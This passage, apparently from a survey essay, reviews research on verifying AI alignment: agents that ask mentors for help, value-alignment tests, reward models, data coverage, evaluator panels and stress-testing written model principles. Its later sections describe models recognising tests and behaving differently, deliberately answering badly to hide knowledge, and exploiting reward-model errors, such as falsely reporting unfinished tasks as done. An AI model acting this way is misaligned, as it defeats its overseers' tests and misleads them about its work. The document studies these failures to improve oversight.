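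Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that their agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor that lacks its restraint, which a mentor could be unable to stop. The agent, like its predecessor, needs more computation than any machine could provide.

A usable version would have to approximate the ideal calculations, probably with a neural network. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines how this would affect the decision to defer. If the approximate predictor's probabilities can be wrong by up to *b*, the expected value can be wrong by up to (*M* + 1) × *b*. A larger penalty *M* makes the agent more cautious but also increases this error. If *M* is 999 and *b* is 0.001, the error can be as large as 1, so the agent would have to defer at a value of 0 instead of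 −1 to be sure of deferring whenever the ideal agent would.

Errors can also be much larger in rare situations. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 training runs, the error in that situation can be up to 10,000 times the average error over all the runs. Even an approximate agent that asks the mentor at all the right times may be unsafe. In a case that Suwandi constructs, neither the ideal agent nor its approximation asks, because their options look good on average. They then choose different actions, and in one of the possible environments the approximation's choice always fails.

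### Small risks over many rounds

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe an agent that learns only which actions its mentor would take, so it avoids calculations over every possible world. In each round, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm, including a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

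Risks that look negligible in a single round can make this product small. With a 0.1% risk in each of 1,000 rounds, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 99% chance, the agent must keep the risk to about 0.001% a round. The usual standard for learning algorithms is too weak for this purpose. It requires only that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, which allows any number of mistakes as long as they become rarer.

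Plaut and colleagues instead look at the whole period and compare the agent with its mentor:

regret = (product of the mentor's probabilities) − (product of the agent's probabilities)

The agent never finds out how risky an action was, because in real life people see only whether a disaster happened. It therefore has to apply the mentor's answers to situations that the mentor has not seen. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works for similar situations, which they call *local generalization*. Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in situation *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action there. For some constant λ,

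|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ λ × (distance between *x* and *x*′)

A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide. If λ is 0.1 per millimetre, treating the larger spot as the mentor treated the smaller one reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01. But if the danger rises sharply above 3 millimetres, a distance based on size alone is misleading, and a suitable measure would put the two spots far apart.

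### When the agent has to keep asking

Even with this assumption, the general result is discouraging. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows, even if the mentor never makes a mistake. The agent either keeps asking or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

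The proof uses situations arranged along a line and divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and which one is safe doesn't depend on the other sections. The wrong action carries a tiny risk, which falls to zero at the section's edges so that local generalization still holds. There are more sections than questions the agent asks, so it has to guess in most of them.

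Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and λ is 1. The agent will choose wrongly in about 450,000 rounds, with an average risk of 0.0025% each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then less than one in 50,000.

### When the mentor's judgment follows a pattern

The agent fails in this example because the mentor's answers have no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues get a much better result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. Roughly, this means an algorithm given the right answer after every guess would make mistakes in a shrinking share of rounds.

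One measure of how hard a class is to learn is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. An agent might know that the team deletes drafts older than some cut-off, but not know the cut-off. The class then contains one rule for each possible cut-off, and its VC dimension is one because no cut-off would delete a newer draft and keep an older one. In the example with the line, every section needs its own answer, so the dimension grows with the number of sections.

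If the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places, Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the number of rounds *T* grows,

expected regret → 0 and (expected number of questions) / *T* → 0

They prove the same for situations chosen by an adversary if the class meets a stricter condition, a finite *Littlestone dimension*.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and usually follows one picked according to these weights. At random intervals it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has not taken in a sufficiently similar situation. The random questions keep wrong choices rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

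### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In the 2024 model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of situations. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to an agent that also has to earn rewards and whose actions affect the situations it faces later. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and an agent without help can't tell which is which.

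Some earlier researchers judged an agent only by how well it did from its current situation, so an agent in Hell could get a perfect score because all its remaining options were equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same place, let them act separately, and compare their total rewards. They show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense also does well by this measure. Such an agent ends up in situations about as good as the mentor's, and acts about as well as the mentor would in them. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's average shortfall in reward per round and the share of rounds in which it asks a question both go to zero.

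They go to zero very slowly if a situation has many features. With *n* features, the limit on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). If all the constants in that limit were one, the agent might have to ask in these shares of rounds:

| Features | 1 million rounds | 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

The numbers are high because the agent starts with no knowledge and has to ask questions across the whole range of situations. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of earlier examples would reduce them considerably. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to detect unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

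### How far a mentor can widen the scope of action

These theorems support a version of the coverage rule in which the agent's scope of action grows as the mentor answers questions. The agent may act alone where the mentor's earlier answers apply, and must ask the mentor in all other cases. The scope can grow safely only if the mentor's judgment follows a pattern that the agent can learn from the features it observes.

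The team's decisions about old drafts probably follow a pattern. Its decisions about contracts may depend on a dispute not recorded in the files, or on which team member answers. A tester could look for a pattern by withholding some of the mentor's answers from the agent and checking whether it predicts them better as it sees more of the others. If it doesn't, the agent should keep asking about contracts indefinitely.

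The tester should also check that the agent's measure of similarity separates routine contracts from those at the centre of a lawsuit, because the agent uses that measure to decide when to ask the mentor.

The guarantees also depend on how well the mentor performs. If the mentor runs a 0.1% risk of disaster in each of 1,000 rounds, an agent with zero regret has only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the job. Mentors may also do worse than usual when an agent hands over to them, because they have to start from the situation it has created.

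A mentor's skill at the task matters less than whether they act safely. According to Plaut and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent in a simpler setting can approach the best possible reward with a mediocre mentor, if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. For the coverage rule, this means choosing mentors who reliably avoid irreparable harm, even if other people are better at the task.

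All these models assume a mentor who is always available and answers the ten-thousandth question as carefully as the first, which is a lot to expect of a person. The agent also learns only what the mentor would do. If a manager routinely deletes files that the rest of the team would want to keep, an agent that learns from the manager will delete them too, and its regret will be zero.

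## A test that checks whether a robot has learned a person's values

Alice's robot and the mentored agent both decide for themselves when to be cautious, and nobody checks what they have learned about people's values. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) designed such a check, which they compare to a driving test. A person asks a robot a few questions, and the answers show whether its behaviour fits her values. The robot has already finished learning, and the tester doesn't need to know how it learned.

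Let V\*(*s*) be the most value, by the person's own reward function, that any policy could achieve from state *s* onwards. Let V(*s*) be what the robot's policy achieves from there. The robot is *ε-value aligned* in an environment if

V\*(*s*) − V(*s*) ≤ ε for every state *s*

The left-hand side is the robot's regret. The alignment is exact if ε is zero. Because the condition applies to every state, good results in common situations can't make up for bad ones in rare situations. An agent that handles 950 temporary files perfectly but mishandles contracts would fail.

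Brown and colleagues look for the shortest test that limits both the probability that a misaligned robot passes and the probability that an aligned robot fails. The tester chooses the two limits.

The definition is about what the robot does, so it covers competence and motivation as well as value knowledge. To connect behaviour with values, Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is *rational*, meaning it always picks an action that is best under its own reward function. If the tester knows that function, she can predict what the robot will do in situations she never tested.

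### From preferred moves to limits on the reward

Brown and colleagues illustrate the method with a grid of white and grey cells. The reward function has two weights, *w*₀ for each white cell the robot crosses and *w*₁ for each grey one. Suppose a person wants the robot to reach an exit quickly, but to go around grey cells if the detour is short.

From one cell, her preferred move leads to the exit across one white cell, and the alternative crosses three. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a robot that agrees with her must have *w*₀ ≥ 3*w*₀, so *w*₀ is zero or negative. From another cell, her preferred route crosses three white cells, and the alternative crosses one white and one grey. To agree with her there, the robot must have 3*w*₀ ≥ *w*₀ + *w*₁, which simplifies to *w*₁ ≤ 2*w*₀.

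The general rule has the same form. Let Φ(*a*) be the total of each feature that the robot can expect if it takes the preferred action *a* and then behaves as the person would like, and let Φ(*b*) be the total if it starts with a worse action *b*. Each such pair of actions gives a linear constraint on the weights:

*w*·(Φ(*a*) − Φ(*b*)) ≥ 0

These constraints are too weak for a test. A robot whose weights are both zero satisfies all of them, because zero is at least as large as zero. But those weights score every route the same, so the robot may take any of them. Brown and colleagues solve this by requiring each preferred action to be strictly better, replacing ≥ with >. The weights that remain belong to the *aligned reward set*, in which every policy that is best for the robot is also best for the person.

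| White | Grey | Satisfies ≥ | Satisfies > | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | Yes | Yes | Takes her preferred routes |
| −2 | −6 | Yes | Yes | Takes her preferred routes |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | No | May take any route |
| 0 | −1 | Yes | No | Avoids grey but may wander on white |
| −1 | −1.5 | No | No | Crosses the grey cell to save time |

The robot's weights need not equal the person's, since doubling them all does not change its behaviour. A robot that would behave well can also fail the strict constraints. For example, if two routes are equally good for the person, a robot that always takes one of them is aligned even if it rates the other far too low.

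### What the tester can ask

If the robot is rational, and its reward is a weighted sum of features that it shares with the tester, Brown and colleagues prove that several kinds of question are enough to verify exact alignment. The number of questions depends on what the robot can report:

| What the robot reports | Questions needed with *k* features |
|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in particular states | At most *k* |
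| The long-run value of states and actions | At most *k* × (*d* + 1), where *d* is the most states that one action can lead to |
| Which of two routes it prefers | A number that grows only logarithmically with the precision required |

A tester who only watches the robot's actions cannot rule out misalignment with any finite number of questions, because a robot that chooses at random may happen to choose well every time. For example, a robot that makes the right move 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 questions without a mistake.

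One of the test environments was an island where a robot gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each step on land and loses 50 for each step in water. Two comparisons between routes were enough to verify any rational robot there. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other checks that it would rather walk on land than enter the water. Two similar comparisons were enough for a map with lava.

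Brown and colleagues also generated random grids and tested robots with randomly chosen rewards. The tests that used weights or preferences between routes made no mistakes. In other tests, the tester could only ask for actions. When she asked about every square where a wrong move would lose a lot, she needed more questions as the grid grew, even if the person's values were no more complicated. A method adapted from an algorithm for teaching robots needed fewer questions and was nearly always right, but it occasionally passed a misaligned robot.

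### Testing a driver when nobody can write down the reward

People can rarely state their reward function, so Brown and colleagues estimated one from a person's choices. For a driving simulator, their program asked her which of two routes she preferred, estimated her reward function from her answers, and turned some of the questions into a test. It dropped questions that repeated others and questions where the two routes seemed almost equally good. A robot passed if it agreed with her on all the remaining questions.

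With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly. One of these tests had only six questions, selected from the 100 that the person had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

In a small pilot with real preferences, the best test was right 72% of the time. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of aligned and misaligned robots, so guessing would have been right about half the time. They supplied the preferences themselves and counted a robot as aligned if its route looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores how the robot would behave in places that a sensible route rarely reaches. Some of their labels may therefore be wrong, so the test's true error rate could be higher or lower than 28%.

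They also tried adding many randomly generated questions, and then almost no robot passed. Many of these questions compared two bad routes, which a robot doesn't have to rank correctly to choose a good one. For the coverage rule, this means a tester should ask about the choices an AI will actually face. The tidying agent has to know that the team would rather keep a contract than free some disk space, but unless it might have to choose between two contracts, it doesn't need to know which one the team would rather lose.

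### Two environments that stand in for infinitely many

A robot that passes in one environment may still fail in another. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester with enough control can build two special environments that together test the robot for an infinite family of environments. The environments in this family share the same states and rewards but differ in which actions are available and where they lead.

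The tester first rescales her rewards so that her worst state scores 0 and her best scores 1. In every other state, the robot can either stay for good or accept a gamble that takes it to her best state with some probability and otherwise to her worst.

Suppose a state is worth 0.7 to the person and she can tolerate an error of 0.05. The gamble from that state has a 65% chance of success in one environment, where the robot should stay, and a 75% chance in the other, where it should gamble. If the robot makes both choices, its rescaled reward for the state must be between 0.65 and 0.75. The tester sets the odds separately for each state, so the tester can use the same two environments to check every state.

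If the robot's errors about the reward are small, then there is a limit to how badly it can do elsewhere. Let γ be the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. If the robot's reward for each state is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of the person's, the robot can underrate her best policy by at most ε/2 and overrate its own by at most ε/2, so its regret is at most ε. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the error is at most 0.05 per state, the regret is at most 1 when the highest possible total reward is 10.

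Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that a robot knows a person's values beyond the tested environments, but the test is demanding even though it uses only two environments. The tester needs the robot's choice in every state of each environment, so a world with 10,000 states requires about 20,000 choices. She also has to know what each state is worth to her. The guarantee does not extend to new states. If the description of a state leaves out whether a contract is part of a lawsuit, neither environment can test whether the robot knows that this matters.

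### A robot that decides when it has seen enough

A robot can also estimate its own regret while still learning. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) had a robot learn from a person's demonstrations and decide when to stop asking for more.

Their robot uses *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's reward from her actions in much the same way as Alice's robot inferred hers from the reward she wrote. After each demonstration, the robot updates its posterior and adopts the policy that is best under the most probable reward function. It then draws many other reward functions from the updated distribution and calculates how badly this policy would do under each:

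normalised regret = (V\* − V of the robot's policy) / (V\* − V of a random policy)

A score of 0 means the policy is as good as possible, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random. The robot then finds the *value-at-risk*, a level that the regret stays below with a chosen probability, such as 95%. With 1,000 samples sorted from lowest to highest, the simplest estimate is the 950th, but the robot uses roughly the 961st to allow for sampling error. It stops asking once this estimate falls below a threshold the person has set.

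Trinh and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments with a limited number of states, a grid and a road, and in two continuous ones, a lunar lander and a world with a lava pit. They scored the robot's judgment from 0 to 1, deducting for stopping too early and for continuing unnecessarily. In the grid and road environments, it scored close to 1 at every threshold. A simpler robot that stopped once its policy no longer changed scored much lower, because several similar demonstrations in a row can leave a policy unchanged without showing that it is good.

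The robot needed demonstrations in roughly two thirds of the states on the grid and the road, and about six demonstrated routes in the continuous environments. That is a lot for such small worlds, but Trinh and colleagues calculate that, for a threshold of 0.1, two earlier bounds would require about 1.6 million and 3.7 million demonstrations. Letting the robot choose where to ask for demonstrations reduced the number needed by another 13%.

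Eleven people then taught the robot. They chose more informative examples than the simulation, which had picked states at random, so the robot needed demonstrations in only 22% of the states on the grid and 25% on the road. They rated what it had learned at 4.3 out of 5 on the grid and 4.2 on the road. These ratings were higher than those for two simpler stopping rules, but the difference was not statistically significant.

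On the road, 8% of people's demonstrations were not the best choice under the reward functions they had written. In simulation, the robot could handle this level of error. It wrongly declared that it had seen enough in less than 5% of cases, as long as fewer than about a fifth of the demonstrations were poor.

Regret suits the coverage rule better than accuracy because it accounts for how much each mistake matters. But here the robot calculates regret from its own beliefs about the person's reward, and in the simulations the true reward was always one that the robot could represent. If the tidying agent represents only the age and size of files, it may explain the team's decision to keep a disputed contract by the contract's age. Further demonstrations could make it more certain of this mistaken explanation and lower its estimated regret, so the agent would still need an outside tester.

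### Which assumptions fail for language models

A language model generates text by sampling, so it may answer the same question differently when asked again. As with the robot whose actions the tester can only sample, no finite test can prove that the model is exactly aligned. Asking the model for its preferences avoids this problem only if the same reward function determines both its answers and its actions, which nobody has shown for language models.

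The assumption of shared features also fails for a large language model. To calculate the constraints, a tester needs a list of the features that determine the model's choices, and no such list exists. Brown and colleagues point out that features can be as complex as necessary, that a neural network can learn them, and that some robots can ask for a new feature when they can't explain what a person does. But asking for a new feature helps only when the person's behaviour conflicts with the robot's existing features, not when the wrong features happen to fit, as with the age of the contract.

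The remaining assumption, that the tester knows her own values, is doubtful for any kind of AI. If a reward is estimated from her preferences, she doesn't have to write it down, but her answers still have to be consistent. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, describes human values as competing, changing, sensitive to context and hard to express, and concludes that a system needs regular monitoring for as long as people use it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that using an AI may change the values people later judge it by. A test result should therefore have an expiry date, especially if the people it concerns work with the AI every day.

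Großmann also cites a proof that a finite number of observations can't, in general, certify an AI's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. This is a strong argument against using one test to clear an AI for everything. It is weaker against the coverage rule, because Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions, and the rule lets an AI act alone only under such conditions.

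### Testing without assuming a rational robot

A tester can drop the assumptions about rationality and features if she asks many more questions. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) cites value alignment verification as earlier work and replaces that method's single reward function with a large collection of requirements. For example, a self-driving car should stop fully at stop signs and avoid rare hazards. Each requirement has its own examples, its own measure of error and its own limit on the average error. Doing better than necessary on one requirement can't make up for failing another.

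The developer trains the system on some requirements, and the tester then draws new ones at random from the same population. She tries several fresh examples of each, and the system passes only if it stays within the limit on every requirement she has drawn. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that these numbers are enough:

requirements = 2 × ln(1/δ) / ε

examples per requirement = ln 2 / (2*m*²)

Here errors range from 0 to 1, and *m* is the margin by which a system must exceed a limit for the violation to count. If the system violates more than a fraction ε of all requirements by that margin, its probability of passing is at most δ. With ε and δ at 5% and *m* at 0.1, the tester needs 120 requirements and 35 examples of each, or 4,200 in all. Reducing ε to 0.1% raises the total to about 210,000.

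Six questions were enough in the driving simulator only because Brown and colleagues assumed so much about the robot. The 4,200 examples work for any system, including a language model, as long as nobody changes it after seeing the results. If a developer does, the tester needs new requirements or a calculation that accounts for the change.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the population she draws from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want. If nobody writes a requirement about lawsuits, her sample won't include one, however large it is. A system may also violate the few most important requirements and still stay below 5%, so each kind of task needs its own test, as each kind of file did in the folder.

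### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that an AI behaves the same way during the test as it does afterwards. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes this assumption doubtful. Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), lists among the main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

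A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after further training on texts that describe how evaluations work. Their scores may have improved without any matching improvement in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

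Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 210,000 examples can give the same misleading result as 4,200. The statistics only rule out bad luck in the choice of examples, so the test could still differ systematically from ordinary use.

Recognising the test affects the results less when the test measures knowledge of values than when it measures behaviour. Even a model that answers only to look good has to know which answer people would approve of, so a correct answer is still evidence of knowledge. There are two exceptions. A model might deliberately answer badly to hide what it knows, or the question might give the answer away. For example, asking an agent whether the team would miss a certain contract tells it that the contract may be important. During ordinary tidying, the agent would have to notice the contract unprompted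 among thousands of other files.

Testers can avoid such hints by taking their cases from real work. If the team keeps deleted files for a month, someone can review a random sample of the agent's deletions and ask the files' owners whether they agree with them. This checks the agent's knowledge and its behaviour together. But a capable model may learn that people review the files it moves to the recycle bin, and act differently when it can delete a file permanently.

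## How far preference data and written principles cover a language model's work

A team can check a tidying agent's deletions one by one, but nobody could review every kind of work a general-purpose language model does, which includes writing code, summarising reports, and advising people on money and grief. Developers teach such a model what people want mainly by asking people to compare its answers and by writing principles for it to follow. To limit what the model does on its own, a tester needs to know which situations the comparisons and principles cover.

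### How comparisons become a score

A rater reads a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a *reward model*, a second neural network that gives any answer a score. The usual method assumes that raters choose according to the difference between two scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Raters are expected to prefer A to B 73% of the time if A scores one point higher, and 95% of the time if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

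Developers then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* to train the language model to write answers that score highly. In a simpler method, *best-of-n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

Researchers can measure a reward model's knowledge of human values by testing it on comparisons withheld from its training. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) tested reward models of several sizes this way. The largest ones in its main experiments predicted the preferred answer about 71% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts and 69% of the time for an assistant's replies. Raters may disagree with one another about some of the comparisons the models got wrong. But even a much better result on this test would not show that a reward model is safe to optimise.

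### A small average error and a worthless answer

Suppose that one kind of answer, such as a confident report that an unfinished task is done, makes up 1 in 1,000 training samples. This answer is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 10. Every other answer is worth 1 and scores 1. The reward model's average error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, which looks excellent. Yet a language model that learns to get the highest possible score will always give the worthless answer.

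The *data coverage ratio* measures how far the finished model has moved from the training samples. Each kind of answer has a ratio, which is how often the finished model gives it divided by how often it appears in the samples. The data coverage ratio is the largest of these. Here the finished model always gives one kind of answer, which made up 0.1% of the samples, so the data coverage ratio is 1/0.001 = 1,000.

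This ratio limits the average error after optimisation. That average is a sum over all kinds of answer:

error after optimisation = sum of (frequency after training × error)

Each frequency after training is at most the ratio times the frequency in the samples, so

error after optimisation ≤ data coverage ratio × average error on the samples

In the example, the limit is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The actual error is also 10, because the model gives only the answer that the reward model gets wrong. At the same ratio, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require an average error on the samples of 0.0001 or less.

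Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a more general version. Let *D*_train be the distribution of prompts and answers on which the reward model was trained, and *D*_θ the distribution that the finished language model meets and produces. Their *coverage coefficient* is

*C*(θ) = √(1 + χ²(*D*_θ ‖ *D*_train))

The χ² divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If *L* is the reward model's average squared error on its training distribution, then

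|average score − average true value| ≤ *C*(θ) × √*L*

Both averages are taken over the finished model's outputs. Tang and colleagues use scores between 0 and 1, so the example's scores and values need to be divided by 10. The average squared error is then 0.001, and its square root is about 0.032. Multiplying that square root by the coverage coefficient, which is √1,000 or about 31.6, gives a limit of 1, or 10 on the original scale.

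They also show that the coefficient is at most the product of two numbers, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in answers. Suppose questions about contracts make up 1% of the prompts that raters saw but 50% of those that users send. The first number is then about 5, even if the model answers every prompt as before. A company that offers the same model to law firms may therefore have much worse data coverage.

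These results are hard to turn into a test. Tang and colleagues note that people's choices between pairs of answers don't normally reveal the reward model's true error, so a tester can't calculate *L* directly. If the finished model gives an answer that could never have appeared in the training data, the coefficient is infinite and there is no guarantee. Even perfect data coverage, with a coefficient of 1, guarantees only that the error in use will be no larger than in training. If the raters never noticed that some answers about contracts were dangerous, the reward model will score those answers just as inaccurately in use.

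### Limiting how far the model moves

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model moves away from its starting behaviour. With the standard penalty, the ideal result of training is

frequency after training ∝ frequency before × e^(score / λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the language model starts out giving each answer as often as it appears in the samples, the example has these results:

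| Penalty strength λ | Worthless answers after training | Data coverage ratio | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 890 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 8% | 83 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2% | 20 | 0.2 |

The penalty would hold back a rare answer just as strongly if it really were worth 10. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty does nothing to correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the model to move away from its starting behaviour when they are confident of an improvement. Staying close may not make later training safer either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that training models cautiously on fixed data could make them exploit the reward model's errors more when they went on to learn from new answers.

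Best-of-*n* has a simpler limit. It can make no answer more than *n* times as common, so the data coverage ratio is at most *n*. If the reward model's average error is 0.01, a developer who could tolerate 0.1 could let it choose among ten answers but not a hundred. This resembles the coverage rule, with the measured error setting how much the developer may optimise. But even if the error averages 0.1 over all prompts, there could still be large errors on the few prompts about lawsuits.

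### What a panel of reward models can detect

Developers can train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. If the models score the same answer differently, at least one must be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained five copies of a language model from scratch, differing only in their random starting point and sample of text, and then turned each into a reward model five times. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on comparisons withheld from training. But when each picked the best of 16 answers, two that came from different copies chose different answers more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. Each also gave the other's choice a much lower score. Disagreement increased further when the researchers trained a language model to score highly on one of the reward models.

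So the panel could detect that the language model had moved beyond the data, which a test on withheld comparisons could not. Eisenstein and colleagues then used panels of five to guide training, combining the scores by methods including the average, the median, and the average minus the standard deviation. Subtracting the standard deviation is a cautious rule like those in Lavaland, and it had a similar problem with the zero point. The raters' choices reveal only differences between scores, so two reward models can agree on every choice and still give the same answer very different scores. To deal with this, they pushed the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

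Panels of reward models worked better than single models, and they worked best when their members came from different copies. Even in these panels, members made the same errors. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote overly short summaries, those trained for summary quality wrote overly long ones, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. In one case, every member of a panel gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

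Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't detect such errors. In the simplest version of their model, each score has three parts:

score = true quality + error shared by the whole panel + the member's own error

With *J* members, the panel's average score has an error variance of (shared variance) + (own variance)/*J*. The expected disagreement is (own variance) × (*J* − 1)/*J*, which doesn't include the shared error at all. Consider two panels of five whose members are equally inaccurate:

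| | Shared variance | Own variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Panel 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The second panel's members disagree twice as much, but their average has a third of the error variance. Adding members to the first panel would help very little because half of each member's error variance is shared. Even a thousand members would be no better than two independent ones.

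No calculation on the panel's scores can reveal an error that all its members share. If some answers were two points worse than everyone thought, and every member overrated them by two points more, the scores would be exactly the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding the shared error requires outside evidence or additional assumptions. A single stronger model is a poor outside check, because random errors in its judgments look just like errors shared by the panel. They recommend using two checks whose errors are independent, preferably two different kinds of check, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

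They also calculate how much harm a search through *K* answers can do. If very large errors are as rare as they would be under a bell curve, the upper bound on the loss of quality grows only with the square root of log *K*, so going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises it by about 73%. But errors don't have to follow that pattern. In the earlier example, the reward model overrates the worthless answer by more than 30 times the error's standard deviation, which is about 0.3.

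*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on school mathematics problems and rewarded according to the judgments of several other models. Its accuracy rose at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even though the solutions were wrong. The researchers could see this because the problems had known answers. Someone training a model to give advice about a family dispute would see the same rising reward but have no answer key to reveal the failure.

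The members of newer panels may be even less independent of each other. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes attempts to reduce the computing resources panels need, including one in which the members share most of a network and differ only in their final layers. Such members probably share more errors than reward models built from separate copies of the network. A panel is still useful for finding answers that people should review, but agreement among its members is weak evidence that an answer needs no review.

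### Searching for gaps in written principles

A written principle can apply to situations that no rater has seen. Developers train models on principles by having a model criticise and revise its own answers, or by rewarding answers that a judge finds follow the principles. Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's published Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

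Principles can conflict, however, or leave a question open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", that earlier researchers had found in Claude's conversations with users. For each pair, they had three AI models write a request that forced a choice between the two values. They then added versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one request, the user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%, with no caveats.

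After removing failures, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios, about 300,000 of them distinct enough to draw different responses. They gave the scenarios to 12 models, five each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI.

To compare the answers, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Opus write a scale for each value in each scenario, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and then score the 12 answers. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the 12 numbers for whichever value divides the models more. If six models score 5 on following the user's instructions and six score 2, the disagreement is 1.5, their threshold for high disagreement. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models did in more than 70,000.

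Next, they checked whether disagreement pointed to problems in the Model Spec. Three models from different companies read the whole Spec and judged answers from OpenAI's five models. An answer failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row below is based on 1,000 scenarios:

| Scenarios | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
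| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When the researchers divided the scenarios more finely by how much OpenAI's five models disagreed, all five failed in 9.7% of the most divisive scenarios and 0.7% of the least divisive ones. Varied answers should make it more likely that at least one complies, so when all five fail, there may be no way to comply.

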